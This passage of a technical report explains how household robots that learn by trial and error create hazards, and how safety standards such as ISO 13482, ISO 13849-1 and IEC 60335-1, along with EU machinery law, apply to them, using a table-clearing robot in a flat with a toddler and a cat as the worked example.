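# Safety requirements for household robots that learn by trial and error

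## How a household robot learns, and where harm can arise

A household robot does physical chores in a home. Robot vacuum cleaners have been doing this for more than twenty years, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. A newer kind of robot has arms and hands, and learns chores such as clearing a table or folding laundry from examples and practice. Private buyers can already order one from 1X, a US robotics company, which offers its humanoid NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month (1X, 2026). These robots still fail often, and an obvious remedy is to let them keep learning in the home where they work. But learning by trial and error means trying actions whose results nobody knows beforehand, and in a home the robot would try them near children, pets and breakable things.

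### Policy, reward and exploration

A robot's *policy* is the learned rule that determines what it does based on what it senses. In most of the new robots, the policy is a large neural network called a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images, joint positions and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs motor commands. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced a language model trained to produce robot actions directly.

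The simplest way to make a policy is imitation. People demonstrate the chore, often by steering the robot, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6* that a policy trained this way gets no better than its demonstrations, and that its small errors compound. Their employer, Physical Intelligence, builds policies for other companies' robots and addresses these problems with *reinforcement learning*, which means learning a policy from trial, outcome and a numerical reward.

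The *reward* is a score for what happened, for example 1 for a glass that reaches the tray whole and 0 for a dropped one. The rewards in one attempt add up to its return, and training changes the policy π to raise the average return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. Since a chore usually yields a score only at the end, Amin and colleagues train a second network to estimate, from the current camera images, how far the robot is from success. An action has a positive "advantage" if its result is better than this network predicted, and training makes the policy more likely to produce such actions.

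The robot cannot learn from any of this about actions that no one has taken. It learns about them through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose outcome it cannot yet predict. A small example with invented numbers shows why a robot explores and what the drawbacks are.

Suppose a robot lifts wine glasses with a familiar grip that gets 90 in 100 to the tray. It has never tried a second grip, which is equally likely to have a success rate of 98% or 60%. For the next glass, the familiar grip is the better choice, because its chance of success is 0.90, against 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79 for the new one. But if the robot has a thousand glasses to move, gives the new grip ten tries, and keeps it only if at least nine succeed, the expected number of dropped glasses falls from 100 to about 69. A robot that maximises reward over the long run will therefore explore by trying the new grip.

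The extra drops come at the start. The robot should expect to drop 2.1 of those first ten glasses instead of 1, or 4 if the grip turns out to be poor. The reward also leaves out most of what matters here, because a drop scores 0 whether the glass lands on a rug or in front of a barefoot toddler. An engineer can add a penalty for breakage, or for breakage near a child, but only for harms that someone has anticipated. A real robot faces a harder problem, because it doesn't know the two possible success rates in advance. *Safe exploration* is exploration that keeps harm within a stated limit during learning as well as after it. Several families of algorithms aim to do this by constraining a learner's trials.

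### Four ways a robot's behaviour can change

The phrase "learns in the home" can refer to four different processes, and anyone assessing a household robot needs to know which of them it uses.

The wine glasses illustrate trial and error on the robot itself, which is called *online learning* if the policy changes while the robot is in use. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents run trial-and-error training in a laboratory on up to eight two-armed robots, revising the training code as results came in. Eight robots reached a near-perfect success rate at putting pins into 4 mm holes in about 40 minutes, while a single robot needed more than an hour and a half. Before training began, the agents built hard limits on the arm's motion, an automatic check of whether an attempt had worked, and an automatic reset of the scene between attempts. Crossing a limit ended the attempt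 at once. The researchers also counted an attempt as a success if the robot succeeded within eight retries. Pins can withstand repeated failures, but a wine glass may break on the first, and a flat has no automatic reset.

When updates are trained on data from many homes, each robot runs a *frozen policy*, which does not change between approved updates. The robots send recordings of their successes and failures to the maker, which trains a new policy and sends it out. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes such a loop with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. A single shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of 96 robots, which may run different versions of the policy as learning continues. After an accident, an investigator therefore has to find out which version the robot was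 running.

Training in batches leaves time to check each new policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in the method of Amin and colleagues, the robot collects experience, training happens offline, and someone can validate the new policy independently before the next round. The robot still has to make the mistakes it learns from, and it makes them around whoever is in the room.

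A robot can also change its behaviour without retraining, because an instruction or a stored memory changes the policy's input. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a long- and short-term memory system for its models, meant for tasks longer than ten minutes. If an owner tells the robot to keep the glasses on the low shelf from now on, it can obey without any change to its policy, leaving the glasses within a toddler's reach. An assessor who approved the policy in a test flat with high shelves would not have seen this behaviour.

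Finally, in teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely. The robot's behaviour during the session therefore reflects the operator's mistakes, delays in the connection and anything the cameras miss. The recording can later be used as a demonstration to train the robot, so the session can also change how the robot behaves on its own months later.

### What the home robots of 2026 use

NEO relies heavily on teleoperation. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, the robot arrives with "basic autonomy" and gains abilities over time; for a chore it has not learned, the owner can book an "Expert Mode" session in which a 1X employee supervises it remotely and helps it learn. The operators wear virtual-reality headsets, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive has said human operators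 would do most of the work at first, and that the company could not improve the product without owners' data.

It is less clear how much of the work the operators still do, and the two accounts cited here do not come from 1X. Ian Stewart, a product-liability lawyer writing in 2026 for the insurance-claims association CLM, puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60 to 70%. However, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), published in late October by the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described the robot on sale simply as working under an operator's control.

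NEO also has a memory that personalises its behaviour, and its specification lists "AI based" continuous adaptation under calibration. This probably means adjusting its motors and sensors rather than how it does chores, but an assessor should ask. In January 2026, 1X released a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) describes it as a way for NEO to learn tasks by watching videos. Learning from video avoids failed attempts in the home, at least until the robot first acts on what it has learned.

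Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, follows the fleet model. Its Figure 03 robots, some of which do housework, generate data for the company's central model, Helix. Figure can then send new behaviours to "the entire fleet simultaneously", so any update, good or bad, reaches every home at once. Figure does use reinforcement learning for the robot's walking, but in simulation. The controller practised on thousands of randomised terrains, where its early falls caused no harm, and then ran on the physical robot without further training. *Introducing Helix 02* reports more than 200,000 simulated environments.

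Figure describes training its robots centrally and updating them over the air, although Stewart writes that the Figure 03 "learns in real time", and a court or an insurer might take him at his word. In September 2026, in its best-known home test, Figure had robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task, with no adjustment to the new homes, which is consistent with central training. It also reports that Figure scored a trial as a failure as soon as a person had to step in for safety. The 44% failure rate therefore combines task errors,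 such as a towel left outside the basket, with safety interventions, such as a person stopping the robot's arm. A safety assessment needs separate counts of the two.

Physical Intelligence comes closest to trial and error. In Amin and colleagues' method, the robot attempts a chore, a person may take over to correct a mistake, and each attempt is labeled by outcome. The attempts and corrections are then used to improve the policy, and the cycle can repeat. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. The resulting policy folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a similar cycle among the company's customers, who collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what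 data to gather next.

In these accounts, the policy changes on the maker's or developer's computers, and a person decides when to release the new version. A robot that rewrites its own policy in a customer's kitchen would be more autonomous.

| How behaviour changes | When the policy changes | Where harm can arise | Who describes using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error on the robot | During use or between rounds of practice | In the attempts, and in wrong lessons drawn from them | Xiao and colleagues (laboratory); Amin and colleagues (in batches) |
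| Updates from many robots | Between uses, at the maker | In every home at once; also in the attempts that supply the data | Figure |
| Instructions and memory | Not at all | In a use that nobody tested | 1X, Physical Intelligence |
| Teleoperation | Later, when the maker trains on the recordings | In the operator's slips, delay and limited view | 1X |

### Hazard, risk and safety function

Safety engineering distinguishes between hazard and risk, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a glass near the table's edge, a cup of hot tea in the gripper, or an arm that swings at the height of a child's face. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A requirement has to account for both, because a robot may often drop a plastic beaker with trivial consequences but only rarely cause a grave injury, such as a splinter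 in the eye.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes in a machine that works all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

A *safety function* is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of harm. The routine for stacking plates is not a safety function, since its failure only leaves the plates on the table, but the speed limit is one because the arm can hit someone harder if it fails. If only a policy's learned gentleness keeps the arm from hurting a child, the policy is also performing a safety function, and every learning step alters it. This is the main reason for giving a learning policy separate limits that are not learned.

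The best-known safety function is the *protective stop*, an orderly halt of motion made to prevent harm. A welding robot that halts is usually harmless. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot is different, because it may halt while holding a load or partway through a task. If it stops while holding hot tea above a dog, the dog is still in danger. A household robot therefore needs a *fallback*, the action it takes when it is not allowed to continue its task, such as setting down its load.

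### Why a home is harder than a factory

About five million industrial robots are at work, according to Rachman and colleagues, and most deployed robots repeat a single job, such as painting cars. A factory can fence off such a robot, train the people who work near it, and present every part in the same position. A home lacks these controls. The adults are untrained, small children cannot read or remember warnings, and pets move around freely. A maker also cannot simply design for a typical room. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes a constantly changing room with scattered objects, narrow paths between furniture, and towels and pillows that shift when the robot touches them.

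Clutter can make a robot's movements dangerous as well as obstruct them. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has snagged on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can follow a collision-free path and still drag the pitcher off the table, so a check that looks only for contact between arm and glass would miss the danger. In their other example, a robot wipes up paint, stops before it finishes rinsing the cloth, and is later told to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean to the cameras but may still have paint on it, so the robot has to take the unfinished rinse into account to act safely.

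Better hardware helps with part of this. The Figure 03's fingertips can detect forces as small as three grams, according to Figure, and NEO's hands also have touch sensing and force control. But *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) treats glassware as the hard case, because good hands do not make a robot reliably autonomous. 1X limits what NEO handles, and its chief executive says the robot does not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR. A robot that learns needs such limits more than one whose behavior is fixed, because it will try whatever they allow.

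### The example robot and its flat

This section uses the example of a robot with wheels and a single arm that clears the dining table in an ordinary flat. It arrives with a policy that its maker trained elsewhere and that can handle common plates and cups. The maker wants it to learn to handle the household's own glasses by trial and error in the flat.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Effective moving mass (the mass that counts when the hand strikes something) | 10 kg |
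| Payload | 1 kg |
| Hand speed | up to 1 m/s |
| Task | clearing a table about 75 cm high, some 60 objects a day |
| People | untrained adults and a two-year-old |
| Animals | one cat |
| Fragile objects | drinking glasses and other glassware |
| Barriers | none |

This robot is slow compared with others on the market. NEO's specification gives a top hand speed of 8 m/s, and because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the same mass moving that fast would carry 64 times as much energy. The flat still leaves little room for error, because a two-year-old is 80 to 95 cm tall, which puts the child's face near the height of the table top where the hand works. If the robot handles 99% of its 60 objects a day correctly, it will still fumble about four a week, even without exploring.

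## Finding which safety standards apply, and what they say about learning

A safety standard sets out what a kind of product must do to count as acceptably safe, and often how a maker can show that it does. Most of the standards that matter for a home robot come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical goods. Following a standard is usually voluntary, though a law can make it the easiest way to prove that a product is legal.

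ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard ISO 12100, describes three types of machinery standards. Type-A standards give basic concepts for all machines, type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, and type-C standards cover a particular machine or group of machines. A type-C standard takes precedence where it differs from the other two types, so the search for a robot's requirements starts with type-C standards.

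### Placing a robot by its scope clause

Every standard has a scope clause near the front that lists what it covers and what it leaves out. To find which standards apply to a robot, an assessor describes its intended use in a sentence or two and compares that description with the scope clauses. The example robot is intended to clear a dining table in a home.

Checking the place of use first rules out the largest group of standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robot applications and cells in industrial settings. The draft ISO 25785-1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay upright, including two-legged ones. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a note refers readers to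 ISO 13482 for other settings. Neither ISO 10218 nor the draft applies in a home. This leaves a gap for household humanoids, because a robot that balances actively can fall when it loses power, and the draft addresses that problem only for workplaces. The maker of the example robot can avoid the problem by using a wheeled base that stays upright when switched off.

The next step is to check whether the robot's product type has its own standard. Robot vacuum cleaners fall under IEC 60335-2-2, which supplements the general rules for household appliances in IEC 60335-1. Robot mowers fall under IEC 60335-2-107, published in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), and a European counterpart, EN 50636-2-107. Another mower standard, IEC 62841-4-12, is in draft as IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026). None of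 these standards covers a robot arm that carries glasses.

That leaves ISO 13482, the type-C standard for robots that serve people outside industry and medicine. The edition in force is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It excludes toys, medical devices, flying and water-borne robots, military robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. It covers three types in particular, including the "mobile servant robot", which can travel to perform serving tasks in interaction with people, such as handling objects. The example robot fits that definition. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a brochure from the UK's standards body, supports this reading by listing fetching and carrying drinks or plates of food among such robots' tasks. For a robot that fits none of the three types, ISO (2019) offers guidance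 on applying the standard to service robots in general.

IEC is also drafting a standard for household robots, IEC 63682, which may overlap with ISO 13482. The original proposal, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, was meant for familiar appliances that gain some autonomy, and it excluded robots covered by ISO 13482. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German page for the current draft, describes a broader scope: the hazards of robotic technology in household appliances used indoors. If the final standard keeps the exclusion for ISO 13482 robots, the example robot stays under ISO 13482; otherwise, its maker may have to meet both standards.

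A robot for the North American market also needs to be checked against UL 3300, a standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots from the US standards organisation UL. IEC 62849:2025, which the Norwegian electrotechnical committee NEK (2026) has adopted, gives performance tests for household robots but expressly excludes safety, so a good score under it is not evidence of safety.

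Catalogue summaries can mislead too. The reseller iTeh's overview of the coming second edition of ISO 13482 lists vacuuming robots and lawn mowers among the standard's applications. But the scope clause of the 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), excludes cleaning robots and mowers that have their own standards. The clause does cover a robot with several intended uses if one of them falls within the scope, so a vacuum cleaner with an arm for picking up glasses would probably count.

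This last rule also matters for a robot that learns, because the robot can take on uses beyond the one the assessor classified it under. Suppose the owner teaches the table-clearing robot to offer its arm to a grandparent who is getting out of a chair. The 2014 edition treats a robot that physically assists a person as a different type, the physical assistant robot, with hazards that nobody considered for a robot that carries plates. A maker that allows learning therefore needs a list of permitted chores, and has to classify the robot again before adding a new kind of chore.

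| Standard | Covers | Status in December 2026 | Example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | In force | Applies |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft, awaiting formal approval | Will apply once published |
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment for all machines | 2010 edition in force; revision in draft | Applies through ISO 13482 |
| IEC 60335-1 | Household appliances in general | In force | Applies where ISO 13482 refers to it |
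| IEC 63682 | Robots for household use | Committee draft for vote | Depends on the final exclusions |
| UL 3300 | Service and entertainment robots | Published | Check for sale in North America |
| IEC 60335-2-2 | Vacuum cleaners, including robotic ones | In force | No |
| IEC 60335-2-107 and EN 50636-2-107 | Robot mowers | In force; European amendment in preparation | No |
| IEC 62841-4-12 | Robot mowers | Committee draft for vote | No |
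| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | In force | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | No |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft | Not yet |

Two of these entries are worth checking for updates. ISO last confirmed the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 in 2020, and its replacement has been at stage 50.00, registered as a final draft for formal vote, since July 2025. IEC 63682 is earlier in the process. BSI opened the draft to British comment in January (*Robots for household and similar use*, 2026), and DIN took objections in Germany until 15 July. ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is further off. It is a working draft that would provide a shared layer beneath the type-C standards.

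### What ISO 13482 requires of a robot that makes its own decisions

Clause 4.2 of the 2014 edition requires the maker to identify the hazards of each design and pay particular attention to eight matters. The first is uncertainty in the robot's autonomous decisions and the hazards that wrong decisions may cause. Others include differences in the knowledge and physical condition of people nearby, uncertainty about the objects that a servant robot handles, and unexpected movement by people, domestic animals and other things that need protection. ISO gives the example of something jumping in front of the robot from the side or from a higher level.

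The list also distinguishes unintended movement, as when a motor keeps running after a fault, from "normal but unexpected" movement, when the control system works as designed but surprises a person nearby. Exploration produces the second kind. For example, a robot trying a new grip may, without any component failing, approach a glass from the side where a child is standing.

Clause 5.12 covers hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. It requires a design in which wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk, and it allows the maker to achieve this either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the consequences of a wrong one. For example, a robot might mistake a mug of hot tea for an empty one. To make this mistake less likely, the maker could add a temperature sensor or have the robot ask the owner when it is unsure. To limit the consequences, the maker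 could have the robot carry every mug upright, slowly and away from people, as if it were full and hot.

Either route can work for a frozen policy. If the policy changes, however, a measured error rate applies only to the version that the maker measured, and the next round of learning may raise it. The rule about carrying mugs holds for any version, provided that learning cannot alter the rule. Nobody has to foresee which mistakes the policy will make, as long as the worst result the rule allows is tolerable.

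Clause 4.3 also requires the maker to evaluate the risk that remains after all its protective measures and prove that it is acceptable. Under clause 4.1, how much risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use, so two makers could set different thresholds for similar robots and both claim conformity. ISO publishes test methods for ISO 13482, but the maker chooses the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable.

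### Cats and glasses in the revised scope

The 2014 edition deals mainly with human safety but includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate". It uses the term "safety-related object" for any human, domestic animal or property that the maker should protect. Which animals and property this includes depends on the robot's intended use. The term is also used in other definitions, such as "protective stop space", the space in which the robot stops if a safety-related object enters it. If the maker names the cat as a safety-related object, the robot has to stop when the cat enters that space.

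In the 2024 draft, the scope "is limited primarily to human safety", and the corresponding sentence no longer mentions animals or property. The final text may differ, and the sample available with the final draft is still the 2024 version, so an assessor should compare this sentence first when the new edition appears.

After the change, a glass that the example robot shatters beside the toddler would still be in scope, because it is a matter of human safety. A glass shattered in an empty room or a cat whose tail the wheels run over would not be, unless the word "primarily" is read broadly enough to include them. The edition of ISO 12100 in force, *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2010), does not deal with harm to animals or property. The 2025 draft keeps that exclusion but adds a note that the same process can be equally effective for assessing such risks.

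The narrower scope is defensible, because a standard that covers everything a robot might damage is hard to test against, and a scratched table does not belong in the same risk estimate as an injury to a child's eye. But a robot learning to handle glassware will put at risk the objects it leaves out, and owners will want their pets protected under either edition. Whoever sets the requirements can explicitly include the household's animals and glassware, so that they are covered whichever edition applies.

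### Learning inside limits set beforehand

ISO/TR 22100-5, a short technical report on applying ISO 12100, directly addresses machine learning. ISO (2021) concludes that the ordinary method of risk assessment can completely address the risks that AI brings to a machine when the maker specifies the intended use and the limits within which the machine acts. The report does not cover machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, or AI that is part of a safety function.

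One of its examples comes close to fleet learning in a home. A laser cutter lifts finished parts out of a metal sheet using more than 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. If the first attempt fails, the machine tries other ways until one works. A central process analyses the data from failed attempts and the successes that followed, and sends the results to other machines of the same type. ISO finds no additional safety measures necessary, because guards keep people away from the cutting table however often the machine fails. The example household robot has no guards, so its maker can't use this argument.

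The example with safety implications is a driverless factory vehicle that uses AI to choose its routes and speeds around people. ISO compares it with an ordinary vehicle whose path, speed and contact with people are all determined in advance. For the learning vehicle, the maker sets only a boundary for its movement and a range for its speed, and its interactions with people inside that boundary are not predetermined. The learning vehicle also adds risks, such as sudden changes of direction and travel through areas without enough clearance. Instead of fences, the maker relies on sensors that slow, stop or redirect the vehicle, and on a speed low enough that contact does no harm.

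Much of this also applies to the table-clearing robot. Its maker can leave open the robot's grip, its path and the order in which it clears the dishes, and fix in advance the area in which the arm may move, its maximum speed and force, and the objects it may pick up. But the report estimates only the vehicle's risk of collision, and a robot that handles glassware can do harm without colliding with anyone. The maker also needs limits for dropped, spilled and badly placed objects, and the report gives no examples of these. "Completely" is therefore a strong word for a conclusion based on one vehicle.

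The draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard, addresses learning by adding the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the clause on identifying hazards. The addition is in an item that, in the 2010 edition, covers the reasons why a machine may fail to perform its intended function. The draft also adds subclauses on remote control, remote software updates and cybersecurity. Under one of its notes, the "designer" of a machine can include the user in the case of modifications relevant to safety, which could matter to owners. Makers should establish whether teaching a robot a new chore is such a modification before they sell the feature.

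### How reliable a limit has to be

Limits protect people only if they work when needed. ISO 13849-1, a type-B standard that ISO 13482 refers to, grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of average hourly probabilities of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. The last column of this table illustrates the ranges for 10,000 robots that each move their arms for two hours a day, or 7.3 million hours a year in total.

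| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 73 to 730 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 22 to 73 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 to 22 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.7 to 7 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.07 to 0.7 |

The standard's risk graph gives the required level from three judgements: how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. In the example flat, the limit on hand speed needs level e, because a blow to the child's face could cause serious and permanent injury, the child lives there and so is frequently exposed, and a two-year-old cannot reliably dodge. If the maker builds the arm so light and soft that the worst contact leaves a bruise, the injury counts as slight and the required level is c. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has its own binding annex on the performance of safety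 functions, which uses severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance, so the required level may differ under the new edition.

A learned policy makes errors too often to be a good safety function. If the example robot handles 60 objects and moves for two hours a day, its 1% error rate means 0.3 fumbles an hour, which is 300,000 times the upper limit for level d. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most fumbles hurt nobody. Even so, a policy would have to improve by several orders of magnitude before its learned gentleness could replace a speed limit.

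The performance level of a separate speed limiter stays largely valid as the robot learns, because the calculation covers the limiter's sensors, logic and switches, not the policy's choices. This holds only if the policy cannot change the limit and a fault in the computer that runs the policy cannot disable the limiter.

Another condition concerns how often the limiter has to act. In one common design, a single channel tests itself at intervals, and the standard's simplified calculation assumes at least 100 tests for each time the limiter has to intervene. If the limiter tests itself every 15 minutes, the calculation allows at most one intervention every 25 hours of operation. That is enough for a familiar policy that rarely reaches the limit, but a policy that is exploring may reach it several times an hour, and the calculation then no longer holds, even though the limiter is unchanged.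 The maker can test more often or choose a two-channel design, but it has to know how often the limiter intervenes during learning as well as afterwards.

A performance level also doesn't measure whether the limit has the right value. A level e limiter set to 1 m/s is very reliable, but it still allows the hand to approach a child's face at 1 m/s.

### What type tests and software checks can establish

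Household appliances are instead covered by IEC 60335-1, which uses *type tests*. A laboratory examines a sample, normally a single appliance, and the result is taken to hold for every unit of that design. This works for insulation, heating and casing strength, which are the same in every unit when it leaves the factory. It also works for a frozen policy if the tests cover the conditions of use. But it fails for online learning, because robots of the same model will soon behave differently from each other and from the sample.

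Testing more often would not make the approach work. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure, because a policy with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing that many without failing. For the example robot, this takes five days. If the policy changes every night, the tester cannot finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

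The standard's software rules apply only to software on which protection depends, such as a program that switches off an overheating motor. They require it to detect faults such as a stuck processor register, a clock running at the wrong speed or corrupted memory. A typical check computes a checksum, a number derived from the whole stored program, and compares it with the number recorded at the factory. This works for a fixed program, but learning changes the policy's weights, so every learning step would register as corruption if the weights were in the checked memory. Storing them elsewhere would leave them unprotected by the check. A sensible design keeps the limits and the protective software in memory that learning cannot change. The 2020 edition also has rules against unauthorised access and transmission errors over public networks. These help ensure that the robot receives the update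 its maker sent, though the new policy may still be worse than the previous one.

A type test can remain valid after a robot's behaviour changes, as mower standards show. The draft amendment to the European mower standard, CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), requires obstruction sensors, which detect a person or an obstacle by contact or from a distance. A laboratory can check that the mower reacts in time and with limited force when it meets an obstacle. The result then holds for any route the mower learns across the lawn, as long as learning doesn't change the sensor or the reaction it triggers. This approach is harder to apply to a table-clearing arm, which has to touch objects and couldn't clear the table if a sensor stopped it at every contact.

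### When the safety function itself uses AI

A speed limit that always applies needs only a speed sensor. If the maker wants a faster robot that slows down near a child, the system also has to recognise the child. In practice it will often use a neural network to do this, and that network is then part of the safety function.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The example robot with a fixed speed limit belongs to the second, and adding child detection puts it in the first as well. The report also grades AI components by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Some fit those standards as they are, some need additional methods, and for the rest no known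 set of methods is sufficient.

The report also covers AI that is outside a safety function but can still affect it, for instance by making it intervene more often, as when a robot that is exploring keeps reaching its speed limit. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples and was still in draft in 2025. A maker that relies on a neural network to detect children should expect to justify that choice at length under either document.

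In a learning robot, a detection network inside a safety function should therefore be frozen, even if the robot's policy keeps learning. Otherwise, every update changes the network for which the performance level was assessed. The slower robot with one limit for all circumstances has the advantage that its safety does not depend on recognising a toddler under a tablecloth.

### Whether the revision can be enforced in homes

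IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) interviews Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, who criticizes the revision of ISO 13482. He argues that safety in a home is not a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what a person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot perceives and does next. He says the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictability and incorrect decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from the interaction between robot and person.

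He also rejects the remedy of defining the conditions of use more tightly. Children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, so a robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is poorly suited to one. Any test of safe behaviour needs a reference person with a certain gait and reaction speed, but older people, who are often the intended users, have no systematic representation in the working groups that decide who that person is.

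This is partly overstated. The 2024 draft has a subclause on verification and validation for autonomous decisions, as it does for most other hazards, and its annex on the performance of safety functions is binding. But a subclause on verification does not by itself set a criterion for passing, and the existing test methods let the maker choose the tests. Makers also have an interest in clearer rules. The International Federation of Robotics, in a statement carried by LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), lists safety standards among the challenges limiting the adoption of humanoids.

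The best reply, from clause 5.12, is that if the maker limits the effects of wrong decisions, nobody has to predict those decisions or the full variety of human behaviour that provokes them. For example, an arm that cannot hit hard enough to injure is safe to touch for both a nimble adult and a confused one, and a laboratory can test it without modelling how people behave at home.

This reply covers much of the danger from a learning robot and is the better foundation for requirements, but it does not cover everything Jae-Seong Lee has in mind. A frail person may step back from a slow, soft arm and fall over a chair. The robot may also obey every limit on speed and force and still put a wine glass on a shelf within the toddler's reach. To prevent that error, the maker would need limits on results, such as a list of places where the robot may leave glass, and those depend on perception, which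 can fail. Trials with older adults and families are still needed to test how people react to the robot, and neither edition specifies how many trials to run or what the pass mark is.

### The example robot's entry

The assessor can now classify the robot as a mobile servant robot under ISO 13482:2014, and name the cat and the household's glassware as safety-related objects. The permitted use is clearing the table, and the robot may learn only ways of handling glasses. The assessor still has to separate evidence the maker can gather once from evidence that is no longer valid when the policy changes.

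| Requirement | What the maker examines | After a change of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, force and working area (ISO 13482) | The parts that enforce the limits | Evidence stands if learning cannot alter them |
| Performance level of those limits (ISO 13849-1) | Components, self-tests and expected rate of intervention | Stands if interventions stay within that rate |
| Electrical safety and heating (IEC 60335-1) | A sample robot | Stands unless new movements load the motors or battery more heavily |
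| Protective software (IEC 60335-1) | Detection of processor and memory faults | Stands if learning cannot write to that software |
| Hazard identification (ISO 13482, clause 4.2) | Hazards of the intended use | Reopen for new chores, objects or kinds of movement |
| Limited effects of wrong decisions (clause 5.12) | The worst result that the limits allow | Stands while the limits hold |
| Reliable decisions (clause 5.12) | The error rate of one version | Expires; measure again |
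| Detection of children by a neural network, if used | The network as part of a safety function | Stands only if the network is frozen and its inputs are unchanged |

Each night of learning can change the robot's error rate, so the maker would have to re-examine any case for the toddler's safety that rests on that rate. If the case rests on the limits instead, the nightly changes mainly affect how many glasses the robot gets to the kitchen.

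## Meeting legal duties for a product that changes after sale

Legislators wrote most product-safety law for goods that don't change after sale. The maker checks the design, declares it safe and sells it, and if someone gets hurt, a court considers the product's condition on the day of sale. A robot that keeps learning can pass every check on that day and become dangerous in its third month. The European Union has revised its main product laws with such products in mind, and most of the new rules take effect between December 2026 and August 2028. In the United States, federal product-safety law has no rules on products that learn, and a maker's main duties begin once it finds out about a danger.

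### Whether a home robot counts as machinery

The EU regulates machines with moving parts through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation (2023/1230). It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides still give 14 January, the date before a correction described by IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software. A maker whose machine meets the requirements declares this in writing and puts the CE mark on the machine.

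The example robot easily fits the definition of machinery because it has a powered drive, a specific application and linked parts, at least one of which moves. But the Regulation may not cover it. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use", other than electrically operated furniture, insofar as they fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive.

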